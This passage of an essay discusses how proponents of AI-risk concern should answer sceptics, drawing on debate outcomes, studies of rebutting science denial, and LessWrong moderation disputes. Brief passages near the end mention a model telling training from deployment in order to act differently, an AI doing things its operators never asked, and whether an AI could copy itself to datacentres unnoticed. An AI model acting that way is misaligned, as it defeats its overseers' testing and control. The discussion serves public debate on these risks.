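The newcomers may have learned something, or they may have moved towards the view of the person who had talked to them for an hour. If a good sceptical speaker would have persuaded them as easily, then a side that doesn't send a speaker will lose them to the side that does.

### The Munk Debate

In June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell in Toronto on the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that 67% of the audience agreed with the resolution beforehand and that 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. The final count was 64% in favour, and LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules because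 the vote had swung three points towards them.

The following week Munk Debates (2023) posted a note saying that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The three-point swing doesn't show that, because it would have been the same if 15% of the audience had gone over to LeCun and Mitchell and 12% had gone the other way. Nobody has said how many people voted by email. Even if they were a random sample of 500, the result would have a margin of error of about four points either way, so there may have been no swing.

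Von Wendt says he was on Bengio and Tegmark's side and had expected them to win easily. He thought they explained their arguments well, but that people who knew nothing about AI safety would still find them hard to follow. Mitchell's point that people have always been afraid of new technology was familiar to everybody. This is a disadvantage of debating in front of an audience that lacks the background, since a critic can raise in one sentence an objection that takes five minutes to answer. Some answers are short, though. One commenter noticed that when Mitchell said a superintelligent AI would obviously not misinterpret people's goals, nobody replied that it might understand those goals perfectly well and not care.

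Another commenter, who was sceptical of AI risk, watched the same debate and thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points. The commenter still moved towards Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell said only things the commenter already knew and agreed with. The commenter also moved further away from LessWrong, because von Wendt's account of who had the strong arguments made the site look like an echo chamber.

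Von Wendt reported that Bengio put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected this in the comments, saying that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop. If a sympathetic viewer who was taking notes could confuse the two, many people in the hall probably did too, and a vote would not show it.

### Answering people who deny settled science

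Neither event can show what would have happened if nobody had replied. To find that out, researchers need to decide at random who hears a reply. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, two German psychologists, did this in six online experiments with 1,773 people. Five were about vaccination against an invented disease and one was about climate change. Everyone heard or read an interview with someone who denied the science. Some then got no reply, while others got the facts, an explanation of the denier's rhetorical technique, or both.

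In one version, the denier says that nobody should have to take a vaccine that isn't 100% safe. A reply on the facts describes the vaccine's safety record and how laboratories check each batch. A reply on the denier's technique points out that this is an impossible expectation, since no medical product, including aspirin, is completely safe.

People who saw any kind of reply were more favourable to vaccination or climate action than people who saw none, by 0.49 standard deviations in attitudes and 0.57 in intentions. The average person who saw a reply had a more favourable attitude than about 69% of those who didn't. Replying on the facts improved attitudes by 0.21 and intentions by 0.33, while exposing the technique improved both by 0.31. These figures are lower because the comparison groups include people who saw the other kind of reply. Doing both was not clearly better than doing one.

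A reply usually limited the damage, but in most of the experiments the audience still ended less favourable than it began. Replies helped most among the people the denier affected most, including American conservatives, though this finding came from exploratory analyses.

Schmid and Betsch measured all this immediately after the discussion. They tried to follow up one group a week later, but different kinds of people had dropped out from different conditions, so they couldn't use the results. In *Counteracting climate denial*, Mendy, Karlsson and Lindvall (2024) reviewed 65 articles and found conflicting results on the long-term effects of efforts to counter denial.

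The basic result probably carries over to AI risk, at least in part. Onlookers who hear a confident claim and no answer will tend to move towards believing it, and an answer will reverse that shift in some of them. This applies whichever side makes the claim, so Soares and the sceptics have equal reason to answer each other.

Other parts of the method don't apply to AI risk. The researchers knew which opinion of vaccines was correct, so they could count a more favourable audience as a success. Nobody can do that for a disputed forecast, because a reply that persuades the audience may move it in the wrong direction. The audiences also began with very favourable opinions of vaccines, averaging about 86 out of 100 in the largest experiment, so a denier had plenty of room to lower them. Public opinion on AI is much more mixed to begin with.

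Replying by criticising the other side's rhetorical technique is especially risky because it assumes they are using a trick, and both sides can make that accusation. A proponent can say that sceptics who want proof of danger expect the impossible, and a sceptic can say the same of proponents who want proof of safety. Someone who names the trick without answering the argument comes close to what C. S. Lewis called Bulverism, which is explaining why opponents are mistaken without first showing that they are.

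Tone seems to matter less than one might expect. Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, had 3,226 Americans read invented social media arguments about vaccines or genetically modified food, some full of insults, swear words and capital letters. In one experiment with 1,200 people, attitudes were 7 points higher on a 100-point scale after a polite reply than after no reply, and 5.5 points higher after a hostile reply. In another, the polite reply did better than the hostile one by about 3 points.

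Even a sneering reply is usually better than none, at least on settled science. But hostility consistently made people see the message as less competent. That may do more harm in a dispute about AI, where onlookers who can't follow the arguments have to decide whom to trust.

### The backfire effect

Some people avoid correcting mistakes because they have heard that corrections strengthen mistaken beliefs. The idea became famous in 2010, when Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did. If this were common, rebutting "just unplug it" might strengthen the belief of everyone in the audience who already held it.

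Corrections rarely backfire by strengthening the belief they were meant to correct. Other researchers later tried to produce this effect in five experiments, with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and none of the corrections backfired. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) describes how researchers and journalists seized on the original finding and exaggerated it. He says the emerging consensus is that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. Schmid and Betsch found no backfire effect, even among the groups where they most expected one.

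A second worry is that repeating a false claim to deny it makes the claim more familiar, and that people later mistake familiarity for truth. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* (2020), the only clear demonstration of this effect was in an unpublished manuscript about a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading the flyer, people remembered many of the myths as facts. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023), Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson failed to reproduce a similar result that other researchers published in 2017.

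This worry seems most reasonable when the audience has never heard the claim. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) tested that case in three experiments with 1,156 people. Some participants read that a footballer would miss a match and that this was not because he had failed a drug test, although nobody had suggested that he had. They were no more likely than other readers to blame drugs, either straight away or a week later. But when the researchers chose stories in which readers would distrust the denial, the evidence that it backfired was mixed.

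So someone who explains AI risk to newcomers can probably mention the usual objections without leading them to believe those objections. An AI company that assures the public its models could never escape may be more likely to raise the suspicion that they could, if readers distrust the company and had not already wondered about escape. These are extrapolations from experiments on other subjects, such as what had happened to a footballer.

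### Whether debating a view makes it respectable

A persuasive reply can still do harm if the existence of a debate makes people think there is something to debate. Richard Dawkins has said that he once asked his fellow biologist Stephen Jay Gould about an invitation to debate a creationist, and that Gould told him not to do it. On this view, creationists get what they want by appearing on stage with a real scientist, even if they lose. In 2014 the science presenter Bill Nye debated Ken Ham at Ham's Creation Museum in Kentucky. Many viewers thought Nye won easily, but Ham said soon afterwards that the publicity had helped him raise money for a full-size Noah's ark.

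The philosopher Neil Levy, who with Varley was fairly lenient about epistemic trespassing, makes a more general version of the argument in defence of no-platforming, the practice of denying certain people the chance to speak at a venue. A university's invitation to speak gives the audience a reason to think that the speaker is credible and the view worth considering. Levy calls this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how good someone's evidence or judgement is. An opponent can refute everything the speaker says without removing this evidence, because the refutation addresses the subject rather than the speaker's credibility. A careful refutation might even add to that credibility, since people don't usually bother to refute cranks.

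Journalists have a similar problem with false balance, which means giving two sides equal time when the evidence is very unequal. If 97% of experts agree and a programme invites one guest from each side, the 3% minority gets half the airtime. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested two remedies on 887 people, mostly students, who watched an invented television discussion about vaccines. Having five scientists face one denier, instead of three facing three, made no reliable difference. Warning viewers about false balance beforehand helped a little, whether or not anyone answered the denier.

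Refusing to take part in a debate works best when it stops the event. Schmid and Betsch advise scientists to turn up except in this case. Suppose a debate would lower the audience's opinion of vaccines by 10 points if nobody answered the denier and by 5 points if a scientist did. Refusing then does less harm than accepting only if there is more than a 50% chance that the organisers will cancel. Creationists who need a scientist to promote their event might well have to cancel. But LeCun has a large public following and can give his opinion of AI risk whenever he likes, so a proponent who refuses to debate him leaves him unanswered.

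The argument is much weaker for AI risk in other ways too. Levy worries that an invitation gives the audience misleading evidence that a view deserves attention. When experts are divided, that evidence isn't misleading, because informed people hold both views and onlookers ought to know it. It also isn't obvious which side would be lending respectability to the other. In 2011 an academic who got one of Kruel's emails could have reasoned as Gould did and decided not to dignify it with an answer. Bender and Hanna still treat the subject roughly that way, which is hard to defend given AI researchers' median estimate of 5%.

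Equal time can still mislead people about AI, mainly because a yes-or-no motion leaves out the views in between. In Toronto, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, and LeCun compared it to the risk of being wiped out by an asteroid, which Tegmark said was about one in a hundred million. A researcher who put the risk from AI at 5% could reasonably have voted either way, but no one on stage argued for that number.

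## Norms for answering sceptics

Most exchanges with sceptics take place in emails and comment threads. These lack even the agreed motion and time limit of a stage debate with LeCun, and nobody has agreed who must read what, who must reply, or when either person may stop. LessWrong's members have argued about such rules since 2009, mostly because they had to decide what to do about newcomers.

### What each side owes the other

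In 2016 Yudkowsky listed the premises behind his fears about AI and asked the economist Bryan Caplan, who was sceptical of those fears, which premises he denied. Caplan (2016) answered point by point, but the method only half worked. The first heading, the orthogonality thesis, combined four claims, including that AIs are not automatically nice and that "moral internalism is false". Caplan agreed about niceness, but he found the other three too "jargony" to know whether he agreed, and wrongly assumed that all four meant roughly the same thing. Moral internalism is roughly the view that anyone who judges an act to be right must feel some motivation to do it, which is very different from the claim that a planner can find means to any end.

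A proponent should therefore give critics a statement of the case in ordinary words, divided into claims that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. The statement should also be short. If each group's statement took an hour to read, the professor with ten groups' reading lists could check all ten groups' claims in 10 hours. And it should be current, since Nuño Sempere complained that many of the arguments he first absorbed described machines quite unlike the ones people later built.

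The more a critic claims, the more they should know about the argument. Someone who asks a question need not have read anything. Someone who says that a particular step fails should have read that step in a proponent's own words and, ideally, be able to restate it to the proponent's satisfaction, as Max Harms did for Bentham's Bulldog. Someone who tells a newspaper that the whole idea is nonsense is rejecting every version of the argument, so they should know the best ones. Likewise, proponents who announce near-certain doom should know what engineers say about training.

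Critics can easily state their uncertainty by giving a rough probability, saying what they have read, and saying what would change their mind. The roboticist who told Kruel that they were no futurist did part of this in a few words. Hayes's "zero" is the worst answer by this standard, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

Either side may end the exchange but should say so. Pei Wang did this when he told Muehlhauser that further argument would be an inefficient use of their time. A proponent who writes "I have read this and don't have time to answer it" gives onlookers much less reason to suspect that no answer exists.

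### "Read the Sequences"

For years, LessWrong's members often answered newcomers' objections by telling them to read the Sequences. According to *New User's Guide to LessWrong* (2023), these originally had about 700 posts. An edited version from 2015 has about 400, and a selection of highlights has 50. The site's moderators estimate that their core readings total more than half a million words, which would take over 33 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

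In 2012 one member argued that the site should enforce this expectation more strictly. The member wanted informed discussion and was tired of threads filling up with corrections of basic mistakes. They added that some critics had read everything and still had intelligent objections, but were hard to tell from people asking yet again whether an AI would know what was right better than humans do. The member therefore ignored both groups, and admitted to missing a lot of good material as a result. On this argument, a reading requirement would help good critics by making them easier to find. One supporter wrote that people should read all of the Sequences or go somewhere else, but decided after many replies that this was too strong and that making an effort was enough.

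Other members disliked the practice. One said that telling people to read a million words before they talk to you is "an extremely rude dismissal". Another worried that members would mistake disagreement with Yudkowsky for not having read him. This may have happened to Kruel when a commenter assumed that he was wrong for the same reasons the commenter had once been wrong.

A defender of the practice once asked a question about personal identity in LessWrong's chat room, and somebody sent them to one of the Sequences. They found it more useful than an argument on the spot would have been, though it didn't persuade them. But they were sent only the essays on their question, not the whole collection. Another member proposed that, as a rule, people should link to the part of an earlier discussion that deals with a sceptic's argument, rather than tell the sceptic to come back after reading everything.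 This takes more work, because whoever sends the link has to know that the passage addresses the objection, but that work also separates a fair referral from a courtier's reply.

### Stricter rules for newcomers

Yudkowsky gave the classic argument for keeping some people out in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009). A fool joins a good online discussion, and its quality drops a little. It drops further if the fool is just articulate enough that members feel obliged to correct them, because the fool then dominates the conversation. The members with the highest standards have other places to go, so they leave first. He thought academics underestimate the danger because universities already keep most people out with fees and grades. He wanted members to trust their own judgement and vote bad comments down. He bet that when members hesitate to do so because they might only dislike the conclusion,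 the comment really is bad at least nine times out of ten.

He based this estimate on his experience of running and watching forums, not on a count. Even if he was right, one in ten of those comments deserved better, and they are likely to include the ones that challenge what members already believe. Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on how valuable those comments are. They matter little on a cooking forum, but more on a forum whose members may be wrong about the end of the world.

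LessWrong's moderators tightened the rules in April 2023, after ChatGPT and an article by Yudkowsky in TIME had brought in many people who wanted to talk about AI. Traffic had doubled in a year. The moderator Raymond Arnold announced in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023) that new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and that the site expected participants to have absorbed the principles in the Sequences. He also admitted that moderators often wanted to say a comment was missing "the basics" but had no well-organised list to send people to.

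In the same discussion, a moderator suggested that someone who has written a poor post about AI should read for about 16 hours, think about one narrow question for about 4, and then write again. That is reasonable for someone who hopes to contribute to research, but far too much to ask of someone who only wants to know why people can't switch an AI off.

The moderators were fairly sympathetic to newcomers who thought AI risk was a doomsday cult, and considered this a reasonable belief for someone who had read one alarming article. But they thought another post saying so would add nothing because so many people had already said it, and they required anyone who wanted to stay to address the arguments. They said they would be excited to see someone disprove particular items on a well-known list of reasons for expecting disaster.

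One commenter under the announcement wanted the moderators to separate people who repeat an old argument from people who challenge a basic assumption. Someone who says "we can just unplug it" should get a link and an invitation to come back with something different, while someone with a new reason for doubting a basic assumption should get a hearing, whatever they have read. Another commenter was working on a program to test whether people had absorbed the Sequences, and somebody replied that it would mostly measure whether they could talk as if they had. A reading requirement has the same weakness, since it favours critics who have picked up the vocabulary over critics with good objections.

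The New User's Guide, published the following month, is milder. It says newcomers may question common positions, preferably by showing what is wrong with the existing arguments, and it sets a much lower bar in open threads. The moderators also publish rejected submissions, without usernames, so that people can check their decisions. Somebody could test Yudkowsky's bet by asking a few informed sceptics which of these rejected posts deserved an answer.

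### Whether authors must answer

In August 2025 LessWrong's head administrator, Oliver Habryka, banned Said Achmiz, one of the site's most persistent critics of other people's posts, for three years. The dispute produced the site's most detailed argument about the duty to reply, though it was about commenting in general and had little to do with AI risk. Habryka says in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (Habryka, 2025) that he had spent around a hundred hours a year, in almost all of the previous seven years, trying to get Achmiz to comment differently.

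Achmiz wrote in 2020 that authors always have an obligation to respond to simple requests for a definition or an example, and that if they don't, "the author should be interpreted as ignorant". Habryka objects mostly to the burden this puts on authors. He guesses that a critical comment takes about a fifth as long to write as an acceptable reply, so a critic who spends an hour a day asking questions can create five hours of work for other people. The critic can also leave at any time without anyone minding, while an author who leaves seems to have lost. The moderators had said that authors had no such duty, but most readers never saw this, so an unanswered question with many upvotes still looked bad.

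Zack Davis, a friend of Achmiz, replied at length in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (Davis, 2026). He notes that Achmiz clarified his view on the day he stated it, saying that anyone could answer the question, anywhere, as long as somebody did. In 2023 Achmiz also wrote that people should feel free to downvote and ignore his comments if they expected nothing useful from a reply. Davis adds that silence is some evidence that an author has no answer, and that a rule against treating it as evidence would require readers to believe something false.

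Davis is right that an author's silence is some evidence that they have no answer, but the evidence is weak when authors who do have one are often too busy to give it. "Ignorant" is much too strong a word for someone who hasn't replied. Ten unanswered questions from the same critic also don't count as ten pieces of evidence, because an author who has decided to ignore that critic will ignore all ten.

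Davis also argues that the ban was unnecessary, because authors could already block Achmiz from their own posts and eight had done so. Habryka thought blocking had failed, because Achmiz went on to criticise authors elsewhere on the site for using it. Davis considers those comments reasonable. They also disagree about how many writers Achmiz had driven away. Duncan Sabien said he had withheld a post because of Achmiz. Habryka had also named Scott Alexander, who told Davis he couldn't remember any personal experience of Achmiz. Alexander later said, though, that he trusted Habryka's memory of an old conversation about Achmiz.

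Arnold suggested a better rule in 2023, during an earlier round of the dispute. He advised authors facing a commenter like this to downvote, say they won't engage, perhaps link to a fuller explanation, and move on. This takes a minute and shows onlookers that the author has chosen not to reply. Habryka followed a similar rule. He said in advance that he would spend at most ten hours on replies to his announcement, and he let Achmiz go on answering in one thread under it for two weeks.

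### Answering once for many people

Some of these quarrels are avoidable if newcomers have somewhere to ask basic questions. In *The 101 Space You Will Always Have With You* (Screwtape, 2023), a LessWrong writer argues that because new people keep arriving, a community has to keep teaching things that established members find blindingly obvious. Otherwise, newcomers will learn the basics only by accident.

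In 2023 volunteers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, began running monthly threads where anyone could ask about AI safety. Under the rules, questioners needed no previous knowledge and didn't have to search for an answer first. Everyone else was asked to be kind and to think very carefully before downvoting a question.

In a thread for beginners, one person exposed one of the weakest points in the public case for worrying about AI by asking why the people most worried said so little about how it would destroy the world. One worried participant said he was partly afraid of giving people dangerous ideas, but mostly he hadn't got around to writing the story. A computational physicist said that nobody would be convinced without a realistic scenario, and that microscopic robots, a favourite example, were a terrible one because nobody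 had invented them. The worried participant replied that if human scientists needed 50 years to invent them, an AI that worked a hundred times faster would need six months. He said his view depended on whether progress required mainly clever thinking or the time and money to run experiments. Andrew Ng later complained of the same vagueness after consulting people who worried about extinction.

Another participant passed on doubts from a doctoral student and some professors of AI, who might never have posted in such a thread. They wondered how a model could tell that training had ended and real use had begun, since this seemed to require remembering its training. Someone answered that the model would only need to recognise an unfamiliar situation, such as a long exchange with a real chief executive while it searched the company's databases.

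The threads also supplied material for AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site that Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started with a team of volunteers. Each answer links to related questions, so a reader who skips ahead is less likely to miss a necessary explanation than in Bengio's FAQ. A proponent can send a link to one answer in seconds, and improving a poor answer helps everyone who reads it later. An AI system could also tailor the explanation to the reader.

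These sites help people who want to understand the case for AI risk. Another option is a contest that pays people to argue against it. The FTX Future Fund, a charity funded by a cryptocurrency exchange, announced in September 2022 that it would pay up to $1.5 million for arguments that shifted its probability estimates about AI far enough. The exchange collapsed within two months, which ended the contest. The design also gave the judges a financial incentive not to change their minds.

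Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, ran its AI Worldviews Contest the following year and divided $225,000 among six essays. Both top prizes went to arguments that would reassure a worried reader. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to make everybody rich or kill them within a few decades, because people would have less reason to save. Rates were not high. Quintin Pope argued that the sudden rise of humans tells us little about AI. He attributed that rise to early humans passing on what they learned in their lifetimes, which their ancestors had barely done, and he saw no similar untapped source of progress in AI training.

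The contest produced the kind of critic LessWrong's members had complained of lacking, someone who knows the arguments and spends weeks on a reply. It probably attracted few people like Hayes, who thought the subject ludicrous and had no reason to enter. The prize also pays only the critics, so somebody still has to answer the winners' arguments or say which ones they accept.

### Arguments that one cannot fault

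All these norms assume that a good argument deserves an open-minded hearing. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl (2018) disagrees. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, he argues that people can sometimes know that an argument contains a mistake without finding it, and that in some of these cases they shouldn't engage with the argument open-mindedly, or at all. By open-mindedness he means being willing to change one's mind.

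Most people accept a mild version of this. If a page of algebra ends with 1 = 2, they know that one of the steps is wrong, even if every step looks fine. Fantl extends the idea to controversial subjects, and thinks that amateurs are in some ways better placed to use it than experts. Scott Alexander's reasoning about Velikovsky gives this some support. Amateurs often miss the flaws in bad arguments, so their failure to find one is only weak evidence that an argument is sound, whereas an expert who finds none has a better reason to reconsider.

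Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur protects someone's knowledge in this way. One difficulty is the source of the amateur's confidence that the conclusion is false. If that confidence came from trusting experts, it is only as good as the experts' own examination of the argument, so somebody must have considered the argument with an open mind.

The obvious objection to Fantl is that he licenses everyone to be dogmatic. The philosopher Saul Kripke posed the puzzle this way: if I know that something is true, I know that any evidence against it is misleading, so I may as well ignore any I meet in future. The usual reply is that new evidence can destroy my knowledge, and then I am no longer permitted to ignore the evidence. Fantl partly accepts the label, and one of his chapters defends "(a different kind of) dogmatism". His permission covers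 only people who know that the conclusion is false, but people who are merely certain can't tell that they don't know, so they will use it too.

Fantl's argument gives neither side much help on the main question about AI. Nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so neither Hayes nor Yudkowsky can dismiss an argument just because its conclusion must be false. It is more useful for narrower claims. A proponent who has read about the break-in at Hugging Face knows that an AI system can do things its operators never asked for, so they needn't keep an open mind about a clever argument that software only does what people tell it to.

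Even then, proponents may have a reason to reply. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that when false and potentially harmful beliefs are spreading, people have good reason to engage with at least some of those who hold them, both to change their attitudes and to add to what the community knows. Fantl, in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, answers that it can be hard to change people's minds while openly treating them as cases to be managed. Proponents who reply to a sceptic for the sake of onlookers face this problem, but they can reduce it by being honest about what they are doing and by not inviting the sceptic to a joint search for the truth when their own minds are already made up.

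### Deciding whom to answer

Someone with an objection in front of them and limited time can get a long way with five questions:

1. Is the objection common? If it is, an answer should be public, so that other people can use it.
2. Is it new? If it is, the replier may learn something, whoever raised it.
3. Has anyone answered it in a form that this critic could read? If so, quote the passage that matters and link to the rest.
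4. Who is watching, or will hear about the answer later?
5. What else would the time buy? The answer sets a limit on the reply, which is easier to fix before starting.

None of these norms depends on how likely the critic is to change their mind. That chance is usually small, and Vael Gates's interviews suggest that explainers are poor at guessing who will be persuaded. The chance of persuading the critic matters most when no one else will see the reply and the replier has nothing to learn.

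Suppose a prominent engineer tells a large following that language models only predict the next word and so can't have goals. This objection is old and common, and good answers exist, but most begin with agents and utility functions, which the engineer regards as philosophy. It is worth spending three hours on a public answer that starts from something engineers accept, such as the fact that companies also train these models to complete long tasks. If 5,000 people read it and each gets a benefit worth ten seconds of the replier's time, the total benefit is worth nearly 14 hours of that time. The replier should answer one round of follow-up questions and then say that they are stopping. If the engineer responds with a technical reason why this training wouldn't produce lasting goals, that objection may be new, and discussing it privately could teach the replier more than another public exchange.

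Suppose an anonymous commenter writes "just unplug it" under a two-year-old post that hardly anyone visits. The right reply is a link to an existing answer and a couple of sentences quoted from it, which takes two minutes. The commenter then responds that an AI could not simply copy itself elsewhere, because the largest models need specialised chips, and few datacentres have enough of them to run one unnoticed. There is still no audience, and the commenter has no reputation or influence, but this is a specific objection to one step in the usual story about escape, and someone could check it by counting datacentres. If the replier doesn't know the answer, the comment is worth half an hour, and perhaps a correction to the linked page.

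A legislator's adviser emails on Monday, before a Thursday hearing, to ask whether operators couldn't just switch a dangerous system off. The question is as common as the commenter's, but the existing answers explain why a superintelligence might resist, and the adviser needs to know what a law could require. Only the adviser will read the reply, but a whole committee may hear what is in it. The replier should put other work aside and write one page by Tuesday, because it would be nearly useless after the hearing. The replier should mark which claims are well established and which are forecasts, and include the best objection and the name of someone who holds it. The adviser has no time to check any of this and may repeat it in public, so overstating the case could do more damage than not replying.
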